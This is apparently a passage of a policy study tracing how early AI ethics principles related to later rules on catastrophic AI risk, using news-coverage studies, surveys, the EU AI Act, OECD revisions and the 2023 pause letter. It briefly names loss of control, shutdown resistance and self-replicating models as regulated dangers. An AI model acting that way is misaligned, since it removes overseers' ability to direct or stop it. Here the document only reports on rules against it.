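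The design compares group 2 with group 1, group 3 with group 1, and group 4 with group 3. Dividing the 5% significance level by three to account for these comparisons raises *z*₁ to 2.39 and the required sample to about 2,100 per group, or 8,400 in all, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. With that sample, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.06 standard deviations to each side, so an estimate near zero would rule out an effect of 0.1.

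### From survey answers to agendas

Even a clear result would not settle the displacement account's claim about institutions. A survey participant can be very worried about both bias and extinction, since raising one rating doesn't require lowering the other. But a ministry has a limited number of officials, and a newsroom has to choose which story its technology reporter writes today, so the limits on attention that Downs described are much tighter in institutions. Readers could remain as concerned about catastrophic risk as before while nobody at the ministry is assigned to work on it.

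The error could also go the other way. An experimenter can make people read a set of principles, but few members of the public ever read one. In an institution, a few people with strong views can matter more than a shift in average opinion. The EU's experts, for example, could shorten their passage on AGI without any change in public concern. Malhotra and colleagues did include government officials, but answering a survey alone differs from negotiating a budget with colleagues.

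Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once believed that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms, makes the same distinction between individual opinions and the coalitions that influence policy. In remarks quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he admits he was wrong about individuals and doubts that the claim holds for coalitions either, because the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The blog post's own view is that the ethics camp has hurt the safety camp by making "safety" an unwelcome word in Washington. Both views are impressions of recent American politics rather than measurements. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention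 as open questions.

To measure those effects, researchers would have to track organizations instead of readers, for example by comparing how ministries assigned staff before and after their governments endorsed a set of principles. The OECD's principles would be hard to study this way because so many governments adopted them on the same day that few similar countries are left for comparison.

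## Press coverage and opinion surveys, 2014–2021

Newsrooms are among the few institutions whose attention researchers can measure, because their coverage is public. If the displacement account is right, coverage of catastrophic risk should have fallen as principles documents multiplied, but no published study appears to show such a fall. In the most useful series, articles about AI as a threat were more common in 2018, when the number of new documents peaked, than in any other year since 2009. But that series ends in September 2018, and there is little evidence on the next two years.

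### Studies of news about AI

In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* described the media as "buzzing" with the warnings of Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. Several teams have since measured newspaper coverage of AI before and after that moment. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers 30 years of the *New York Times*. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) samples five newspapers, and *AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) covers only articles about the ethics of AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* counts ethics news and all AI news separately.

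| Study | Articles | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | All *New York Times* articles, over 3 million | Jan 1986–May 2016 | Paid online workers labeled 8,000 paragraphs on AI or robots |
| Chuan and colleagues | 399, sampled from 2,485 | Jan 2009–Sept 2018 | Three trained coders |
| Ouchchy and colleagues | 254 on AI ethics, in English | 2014–Oct 2018 | Manual coding |
| AI Index, ethics news | 3,661, from news sites and blogs in English | Aug 2018–Aug 2019 | Software grouped articles with similar language |
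| AI Index, all AI news | Online news in 65 languages | Jan 2017–mid-2019 | Keywords |

Fast and Horvitz found that the fear of losing control of AI appeared in more than three times as large a share of the *Times*'s AI articles by the mid-2010s as in the 1980s. It was still rare. Annotators found it only 231 times in 30 years of coverage, even though a paragraph counted if just one of its three readers applied the label. When the researchers checked this rule on another label, military uses of AI, about one paragraph in five turned out not to belong. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

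In those years, some of the concern about AI and "ethics" was fear of disaster. Fast and Horvitz found that worries about AI lacking ethical reasoning had also become more common, and they attributed some of the increase to existential fears. One 2015 article explained that Musk and Hawking worried about machines that make decisions but have no morality. Two or three years later, most articles on AI ethics were about privacy, bias and similar problems. So a rise in "ethics" coverage between 2015 and 2018 could partly reflect a change in what journalists meant by the word.

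The *Times* data end four months before the Partnership on AI was founded, so we use data from Chuan and colleagues for the boom itself. Their coders recorded every topic an article covered. Ethics appeared in 8.1% of the sampled articles from 2017 (about 10) and 26.8% of those from 2018 (about 38). Threat, a separate topic, also reached its highest level in 2018. Both kinds of concern therefore grew in the year when the number of documents peaked, as the continuity account, but not the displacement account, predicts.

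Chuan and colleagues do not give the exact share for threat or define the category, so it may include dangers much smaller than extinction. The ethics topic was broad enough to include an article about using AI against the illegal wildlife trade. The sample has about 10 articles from 2014 and 24 from 2015, too few for a reliable baseline, compared with 142 from less than nine months of 2018. Because news about AI grew so much, a topic's share could fall even as the number of articles about it rose.

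The coders also rated how specifically articles discussed each risk. They rated the discussion of misuse, lost jobs and privacy as specific, and that of threats to human existence as vague. A reader of these newspapers in 2018 would have come across the idea that AI might destroy humanity, but probably not an argument for it.

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) explains why the idea stayed in the news. It gives a chronology of warnings by famous scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs from 2014 to 2018 and traces their influence on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos considers these people's knowledge of AI questionable, despite their achievements in other fields. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos again dated Hawking's and Musk's influence on AI policy debates to 2014–2018. These dates are one more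 reason to doubt that the alarm had faded by 2017, but a chronology of selected events can't show whether warnings became more or less frequent.

### Principles documents as news

The documents themselves did become news. Frameworks and guidelines were the largest theme in the AI Index's collection of ethics news, with 32% of the articles, or nearly 1,200. Many were about texts that the EU and the OECD published in those 12 months. Another 11% covered the ethics advisory groups of large technology companies. Google's nine-day council fell within the same period.

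The table compares these themes with the issues that Ouchchy and colleagues found. The software assigned each article to one theme, but Ouchchy's team could give an article several codes, so the table is more useful for comparing priorities than for tracking change over time.

| Subject | AI Index, 2018–19 | Ouchchy and colleagues, 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and guidelines | 32% | 11% recommended writing them |
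| Privacy | 14% | 22% |
| Bias | 11% | 22% |
| Transparency | 7% | 18% |
| Safety | No separate theme | 7% |
| Loss of control or extinction | No separate theme | Not among the ten most common issues |

Safety ranked tenth on Ouchchy's list, with 19 articles, so no single code for loss of control or extinction can have appeared in more than 19. Several narrower codes could add up to more, since the team had one group of codes for control of AI and another for human-like AI.

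Neither study is a fair test of whether catastrophic risk had disappeared from the news. Ouchchy's team searched for articles in which a word such as "ethics" or "moral" appeared close to a term for AI, so they would have missed a report on superintelligence that used no such word. The AI Index took its search terms from Harvard's list of themes in principles documents, including fairness, transparency and accountability, so it is unsurprising that the articles it found covered the same subjects as the documents. The terms did include "human control" and "safety and security", so some articles on advanced AI could have been included.

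TechNode and Engadget both mentioned advanced AI in their articles on the Beijing and White House texts, but nobody seems to have counted how many articles on AI guidelines mention a catastrophe. Articles usually follow the text they report on, and most of the guidelines did not mention AGI, so most articles about them probably didn't either. The omission would count as displacement only if the journalists would otherwise have written about superintelligence.

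Ethics was also a small part of AI news. The AI Index's wider count covers articles that contained "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning". Of these, 17.7% also contained a word such as "jobs" or "unemployment", 2.4% contained "bias" or a variant, and 0.99% mentioned killer robots or autonomous weapons. The count did not include extinction or superintelligence, but bias appeared in so few articles that it could hardly have pushed another subject out of the news. If any worry did, it was more likely jobs.

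### What Americans feared in 2018

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey about AI of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. The survey took place in June 2018, the month Google published its principles. Zhang and Dafoe were both affiliated with a governance center at FHI, so an existential-risk organization chose the questions.

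Each participant considered five problems chosen at random from a list of 13, rating how important it was that governments and companies manage each one carefully and estimating how likely it was to affect large numbers of people within ten years. Surveillance, false and harmful content online, cyberattacks and data privacy ranked highest when the researchers combined the two ratings. Bias in hiring was in a middle group with value alignment. Bias in criminal justice was in the lowest group, with critical failures of AI systems.

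That last item described an accident in a military or infrastructure system that kills at least a tenth of humanity. It got the lowest importance rating, below value alignment, which the survey illustrated with machines that, while doing their jobs, physically harm people. Zhang and Dafoe attribute the low rating to people giving less weight to what they thought improbable. Participants also placed harm from AI near the bottom of 15 global risks for the next ten years, in both likelihood and impact.

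Survey participants were more pessimistic about the long run, when asked to consider machines that outperform the typical person at almost every economically relevant task.

| Expected effect on humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

The median participant also gave such machines a 54% chance of existing by 2028. About one American in eight therefore accepted something close to Bostrom's warning in the middle of the peak year for principles documents, though some of them may not have expected extinction. Respondents may have expected the worst harm to come more than ten years later, which would explain why they ranked AI low among near-term risks. The survey can't show whether this concern had grown or shrunk since 2015, because Zhang and Dafoe had no earlier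 answers to the same question.

### What machine learning researchers wanted in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) put similar questions to people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They invited 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. The table shows the respondents' average importance ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, next to the closest principle in Jobin and colleagues' count of 84 documents.

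| Problem | US public, 2018 | Researchers, 2019 | Closest principle, documents out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 2.62 | 2.55 | Privacy, 47 |
| Surveillance | 2.56 | 2.53 | Privacy, 47 |
| Cyberattacks | 2.59 | 2.40 | Non-maleficence, 60 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.53 | 2.59 | Justice and fairness, 68 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.54 | 2.18 | Justice and fairness, 68 |
| Critical failure of AI systems | 2.47 | 2.57 | Non-maleficence, 60 |

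The public put privacy first, while the documents mentioned fairness more often. The mismatch is small, because the public's averages for all 13 problems lie within 0.15 points of each other. The documents roughly covered what people considered important, but they were further from public opinion on advanced AI, which the best-known company lists did not mention. A company could have defended this omission by arguing that most people did not expect a catastrophe soon, although more than a few feared one.

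The last row is misleading. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers cared slightly more about critical failures than the public did, but the two groups read different descriptions. The examples given to researchers were a regional power outage lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash, while the public read about the death of a tenth of humanity. We can't tell from these answers which group was more worried about catastrophic risk.

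A change of wording also makes it harder to interpret the survey's best-known result, that 68% of researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. The 2016 survey gave "research on long-term existential risks from AI systems" as an example of safety research. The 2019 version dropped that example and described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the different definitions may explain some of the increase. If so, researchers were more willing to support safety when its description left out existential risk, and drafters of principles documents would have had a similar reason to choose mild wording. Nobody knows how many of the 68% had advanced AI in mind.

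Researchers also rated how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, again from 0 to 3. Scientific associations scored above 2, the EU 1.98, the Partnership on AI 1.89, the United Nations 1.74 and the US government 0.94. The American public trusted the United Nations much less than researchers did (1.06), but rated the Partnership fairly well compared with the other bodies on its list. Several issuers of principles thus had enough credibility to reassure people. Neither survey included questions about whether participants had read a principles document or worried less because of one, so the results don't show whether the principles did reassure them.

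### Documents and coverage year by year

No single study measures coverage of existential risk for every year of the boom, so the last column of the table combines several studies. The document counts come from the 2021 AI Index.

| Year | New documents | Evidence on coverage of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Not covered | Wide coverage of the warnings by December |
| 2015 | 2 | Loss of control far more common in the *New York Times* than in the 1980s |
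| 2016 | 2 | The same, to May |
| 2017 | 17 | No published figure |
| 2018 | 45 | Threat at its highest share in five US newspapers, to mid-September |
| 2019 | 28 | No theme of its own in ethics news |
| 2020 | 23 | No published figure |

Coverage seems to have risen with the number of new ethics documents, at least until September 2018, and no one has measured a fall before the documents peaked. This counts against the simplest version of the displacement account, in which each new set of principles reduced the attention given to catastrophic risk. It also counts against the idea that the alarm had already died out on its own by the time most of the documents appeared.

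Coverage may still have fallen after 2018. Some of the most important texts, including the EU guidelines and the OECD recommendation, came out in 2019, and newspapers could have taken months to change what they wrote about. But the studies that extend past 2018 give little evidence either way. *Media's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* found that negative stories in three US newspapers centered on privacy and surveillance, but it treats its 166 articles from 2014 to 2023 as a single group. *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic* covers only 35 articles, all of which also mention the disease. Roe and Perkins, in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, examined 671 British headlines, but these came from the first five months of 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a new wave of coverage.

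If coverage did fall in 2019 or 2020, the cause could also have been boredom with an old story, fewer warnings from celebrities (Hawking died in March 2018), scandals over data and bias, declining interest in AI generally, or the pandemic. A correlation with the number of documents can't separate these explanations, because they all apply to the same few years and there are only about six annual figures.

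Some of the events that drove press coverage of AI ethics may also have prompted the ethics documents. In March 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. Ouchchy and colleagues think this scandal may explain why so many articles that year called for public involvement in AI. It also gave companies and governments a reason to publish principles. Journalists may have encouraged the boom directly, since the most common recommendation in the articles Ouchchy and colleagues studied was to develop ethical guidelines. In either case, documents and ethics coverage would have risen together even if the documents had no effect on what newspapers printed.

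A drop in the number of articles on superintelligence would mean little if newspapers were losing interest in AI as a whole, so a good test would measure the topic's share of AI coverage. According to the AI Index, Americans' searches for "artificial intelligence" had been slowly declining since early 2018. Mentions of AI in the British and Canadian parliaments peaked in 2018 and fell in 2019, though they kept rising in the US Congress.

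Such a test could also compare news outlets. In the AI Index's collection, guidelines and frameworks accounted for 45% of the articles from Swiss sources, against 32% overall. If these documents displaced catastrophic risk, the risk's share of AI coverage should have fallen more in outlets that reported heavily on guidelines than in outlets that ignored them.

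## Where the texts went after 2020

The continuity account is right only if someone later used the mild language of the principles documents to address catastrophic risk. This happened at least twice in 2023. FLI quoted two sets of principles when it called for a pause in AI development, and the OECD presented a new group, which discusses AGI, as part of the work on its own principles. But the EU's binding rules on losing control of AI take their wording from texts from 2023, not from the guidelines its experts had argued over in 2019.

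A later text may cite an earlier one, share drafters with it, or just use similar words. A citation is the best evidence of a link, though people sometimes cite a document out of politeness. Similar wording proves little when the words are as common as "safety" or "human control".

### The 2019 guidelines in the EU's AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it based the main requirements on the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organizations had tried out. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants.

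Lawmakers cite the guidelines by name in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law and create no duties themselves. Recital 7 says the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements, calls them "non-binding ethical principles" and says they should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* compares the guidelines with the 2021 proposal. ALLAI is a Dutch organization that Virginia Dignum founded with two other members of the expert group. The table combines the paper's list of missing items with the proposal's headings.

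| Requirement of 2019 | Rule for high-risk systems in 2021 | Missing, according to ALLAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, accuracy and security | Nothing |
| Privacy and data governance | Data governance | Privacy |
| Transparency | Information for users | Explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No separate rule | Non-discrimination |
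| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate rule | Both kinds of well-being |
| Accountability | Documentation and record-keeping | Nothing |

Privacy and non-discrimination were common themes of the boom, but other EU laws already covered them, which may explain why the Commission left them out here.

In their assessment list, the experts asked whether a system had a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. Under the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A checklist question became a legal duty, as the routinization account predicts. Some of the red lines that Thomas Metzinger had failed to get into the guidelines also became law, including a ban on social scoring and limits on police use of live facial recognition.

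Recital 27 does not include the paragraph on long-term concerns or its footnote 76. The closest phrase, "monitoring and assessing the long-term impacts on the individual, society and democracy", appears under well-being and does not refer to AGI.

### Where the rules on loss of control came from

The 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, so it was badly suited to a model that people could put to thousands of uses. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, describes how lawmakers dealt with this gap:

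- **August 2021.** FLI and others warned the Commission that the proposal had no answer to general-purpose AI.
- **November 2021.** Slovenia, which then chaired the council of EU governments, suggested that such AI might need separate treatment. France developed the idea in 2022.
- **Late 2022.** The governments agreed on some obligations for providers of general-purpose systems, at about the time that OpenAI released ChatGPT.
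- **June 2023.** The European Parliament proposed a tiered set of rules for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products.
- **December 2023.** Negotiators agreed on basic duties for all providers of general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk".

Uuk works for FLI and helped influence these provisions, so the account naturally stresses FLI's early warning. But Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) give a compatible history in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. They describe Parliament's text of June 2023 as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI, and the subject as one of the most controversial in the final talks, which ended with a 36-hour session. The idea of separate rules is therefore older than ChatGPT, but the strict tier for the most capable models came after its release.

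The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's provider must then evaluate it, test it with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. No well-known document from the boom set such a threshold.

*Recital 110* lists the dangers lawmakers had in mind and attributes part of the list to "international approaches". It does not mention the 2019 guidelines. Several of its phrases match texts that governments and companies had published in the previous five months.

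| Danger | Wording in *Recital 110* | Earlier text with nearly the same wording |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration, from the British government's AI safety summit, Nov 2023 |
| Weapons | "barriers to entry can be lowered" | Companies' commitments to the White House, July 2023; G7 code of conduct, Oct 2023 |
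| Self-copying models | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" | The same two texts |
| Chain reactions | "up to an entire city" | G7 code of conduct, Oct 2023 |

The declaration and the Act use an identical phrase on loss of control, and the two texts are only weeks apart, so coincidence is very unlikely. The phrase shares only the word "alignment" with the expert group's 2018 footnote on AGI, which the group later cut.

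This makes the AI Act a good example of soft law becoming binding law, though most of the soft law on extreme risks dates from 2023, not from the boom. There is one indirect connection to the boom, since the G7 described its code as building on the OECD's AI principles and the EU then used wording from the code. However, the dangers in the table do not appear in the OECD text.

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. The Code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code is not one of the codes of conduct that Recital 27 connects with the 2019 guidelines, despite the similar name. However, the recital calls for applying the seven principles to AI models "when possible", which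 is the most direct link between the guidelines and this part of the Act.

The people involved provide a stronger link than the text. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Commission on which models to classify as having systemic risk, and can alert it to new dangers. Its chair, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took part in drafting at Asilomar and at the IEEE as CSER's director. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, a nonprofit whose co-founders sat on the OECD's expert group.

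### The state of the Act in late 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

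The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These rules are the part of the Act that draws most on the 2019 guidelines, and companies do not yet have to follow them. The Commission can already enforce the part on systemic risk, which draws little on the guidelines.

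### The OECD's definition and its new safety clause

Lawmakers have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system more faithfully than any of its principles. The OECD (2024) reported to ministers that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI had adopted the definition. The Act's version is almost identical to the OECD's and lists the same outputs: "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".

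The EU and the Council of Europe both used the revised definition of November 2023, so their laws can also apply to a system that develops its own goals. But a definition only determines which systems a law covers, and lawmakers can adopt it without sharing any particular worry about those systems.

The OECD's principle on safety changed more. Governments adopted the new version on May 3, 2024.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
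|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | No "unreasonable safety risk" | The same, with security added |
| Systems that misbehave | No provision | People can override, repair or decommission them |
| False information | No provision | Protect the integrity of information where technically feasible |
| Traceability and risk management | Part of the safety principle | Moved to the accountability principle |

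The second row responds directly to fears of losing control. In the report to ministers, the OECD suggested adding the clause because this risk had been "a key discussion topic" at the British summit. The clause covers systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" (OECD, 2024), so it could apply to a faulty chatbot as well as to a highly capable system that resists its operators.

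This is mixed evidence for the continuity account. The OECD added concern about control to a text that had barely addressed it, so the principles later became a way to express that concern. But they had not sustained it in the meantime, and the impulse for the change came from a summit four and a half years after the governments adopted the original text.

Several governments told the OECD that the principles were not enough without regulation, and some found them hard to put into practice. Only seven governments answered a question about the main risks of generative AI, and most of them chose cyberattacks and disinformation.

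### The OECD's group on AI futures

In 2023 the OECD also formed an expert group to study where AI might lead. According to its founding note, experts broadly agree that people should plan for AGI and reduce its risks well before anyone develops it. The note opens with a sentence on AI's "far-reaching and global implications" from the preamble to the 2019 principles, and presents the group's work as a way to help implement them. Officials used one of the calmest sentences of the boom to introduce work on AGI, much as the continuity account would lead one to expect.

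The group has three chairs. Stuart Russell runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi works for IBM and had been at Asilomar, and Michael Schönstein was a German government official. Unlike the group that prepared the 2019 principles, this one included existential-risk organizations. The OECD listed Anthony Aguirre of FLI, Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a book on existential risk, among the participants in the group's first meeting on July 13, 2023. AI Now and Access Now also sent people.

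Like the EU's experts, the members disagreed about AGI. They differed on whether it was likely, what it might do and how much attention it deserved compared with present harms. They chose to record these disagreements instead of forcing a consensus. Recording disagreements was harder for the EU's group because 52 people had to sign its text.

A year later AGI was still "a continuous theme" of the group's discussions, according to the OECD's summary of a meeting in June 2024. Some members wanted a separate line of work on what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027. Others thought AGI already got too much attention, and one argued that large technology companies promoted the subject to attract funding. By then the group had identified 38 possible risks and 66 policy options, but the options were non-binding advice.

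This work began before ChatGPT, which probably increased interest in it. OECD's *AI Futures* lists a January 2022 discussion with MIT on AI in 2032 and an October 2022 discussion on emerging future risks.

### The pause letter

On March 22, 2023, FLI published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the letter's first paragraph, FLI quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and needs matching care and resources. FLI then complained that "this level of planning and management is not happening".

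This is the clearest case of someone using a principles document to hold AI developers to a promise about advanced AI. It also shows that a vague sentence can be useful, since FLI could still argue that a race between laboratories fell short of any reasonable reading of it. FLI did not quote principle 21, a more obvious choice because it names existential risk.

FLI, a campaign group, also cited the OECD principles. It wanted developers to agree on safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and in a footnote it gave the OECD's rule that AI must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk" as precedent. FLI was now using this general rule to argue for limits on the most advanced AI.

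No major laboratory announced a pause in response, and FLI could not enforce a principle that people had signed as individuals. Two months later Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who had both been at Asilomar, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement cited no earlier document, so people who had taken part in the boom could evidently express the concern without its texts.

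### UNESCO and the United Nations

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. The United States was not among them because it had left the organization. The text resembles those of 2018 and 2019, with principles on fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, but no passage on AGI or human extinction. Its main statement about the long term is that AI could challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency", a worry about human dignity rather than survival. The states also agreed that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

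Yi Zeng, who had led the drafting of the Beijing principles, was one of the experts who prepared UNESCO's text, but the UNESCO text has no clause on superintelligence like the one in the Beijing principles. This limits the continuity account, because advocates of a concern do not automatically carry it from one document to the next.

Zeng joined the AI advisory body that the UN Secretary-General appointed in October 2023. James Manyika of Google co-chaired it, and the other members included Jaan Tallinn, Virginia Dignum and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. In September 2024 the body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, limited them to non-military AI, and included transparency, accountability and human oversight among the subjects for discussion.

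In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members over the objections of the United States. The panel's job is to assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, so it can examine catastrophic risk but does not have to prioritize it. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Several people connect these bodies with the boom, but their mandates leave open how much they will do about losing control of AI.

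### Safety summits and institutes

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed on at the British summit in November 2023, lists transparency, fairness, accountability, safety, human oversight and privacy as matters that need attention, though it does not name any earlier set of principles. The governments then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They called all of these issues critically important, both the usual themes of the boom and the fear that most of its documents had omitted.

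At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders welcomed the OECD's updated principles. The February 2025 Paris summit statement cites UNESCO's recommendation but contains very little on catastrophic risk. A summit text can therefore cite the older principles without giving more attention to the dangers raised in 2014.

The first government safety institutes also date from the British summit. Britain's institute made loss of control one of its early priorities for testing models. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024. Christiano had been on the IEEE's committee on superintelligence, but his years of AI safety work at OpenAI and his own research center probably prepared him for the job more than the committee's chapter did.

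### Which links are more than a resemblance

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account of the talks, which Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The phrase could have come from many places. One of the Asilomar principles is called "Human Control", and China's State Council asked for "controllable" AI in 2017. The most likely model is the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, since it involved the same two governments. Without drafting records, we can't trace the wording to any of these texts.

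The table sorts the main cases.

| Later text or body | Earlier document | Kind of link | Deals with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | EU guidelines, 2019 | Direct citation | No |
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | EU guidelines, 2019 | Some of the same people; slight resemblance | Yes |
| OECD safety clause, 2024 | OECD principles, 2019 | Same institution, revising its own text | Yes, in general terms |
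| OECD group on AI futures | OECD principles, 2019 | Direct citation, same institution | Yes |
| Pause letter | Asilomar and OECD principles | Direct citation; FLI also hosted Asilomar | Yes |
| UN advisory body | Several | Same people | Partly |
| Bletchley Declaration | None named | Resemblance | Yes |
| Paris summit statement | UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Direct citation | Hardly |
| US–China talks, Nov 2026 | None named | Resemblance | Unclear |

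In discussing catastrophic risk, only FLI and the OECD directly cited the boom's texts, and both mostly cited their own. FLI also applied the OECD's safety principle to extreme risk, the only case here of an outsider using a mild sentence from the boom that way.

### Whether the same rules would have come anyway

New technology and new actors could have produced most of these rules even if nobody had published principles between 2016 and 2020. GPT-4 made worries about advanced AI much easier to explain to a minister than Bostrom's book had. The White House, the British government and the AI companies then wrote most of the wording on extreme risks within a few months. New York has since passed a law on severe risks from the most advanced models without an expert group like the EU's.

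The links between people don't resolve this objection. FLI and CSER existed before the boom, and their staff would probably have warned the Commission in 2021 even without an Asilomar list or an EU guideline to cite. Their later influence shows that the concern survived, but people and organizations can sustain a concern without a document.

The early dates are a better reply to the objection, but only a partial one. FLI's warning about general-purpose AI, the British strategy that named AGI as a long-term risk and the OECD's first discussions of the future all came before ChatGPT, so public excitement in 2023 can't have caused them. Advances in the systems themselves may have, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and specialists could already see that one model could do many different tasks.

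The principles probably made the biggest difference to how quickly governments could act. The OECD added its clause on overriding unsafe systems only six months after the Bletchley summit, because 46 governments had already accepted the recommendation and just had to amend it. Negotiating a new text would almost certainly have taken longer, and some of those governments might not have joined.
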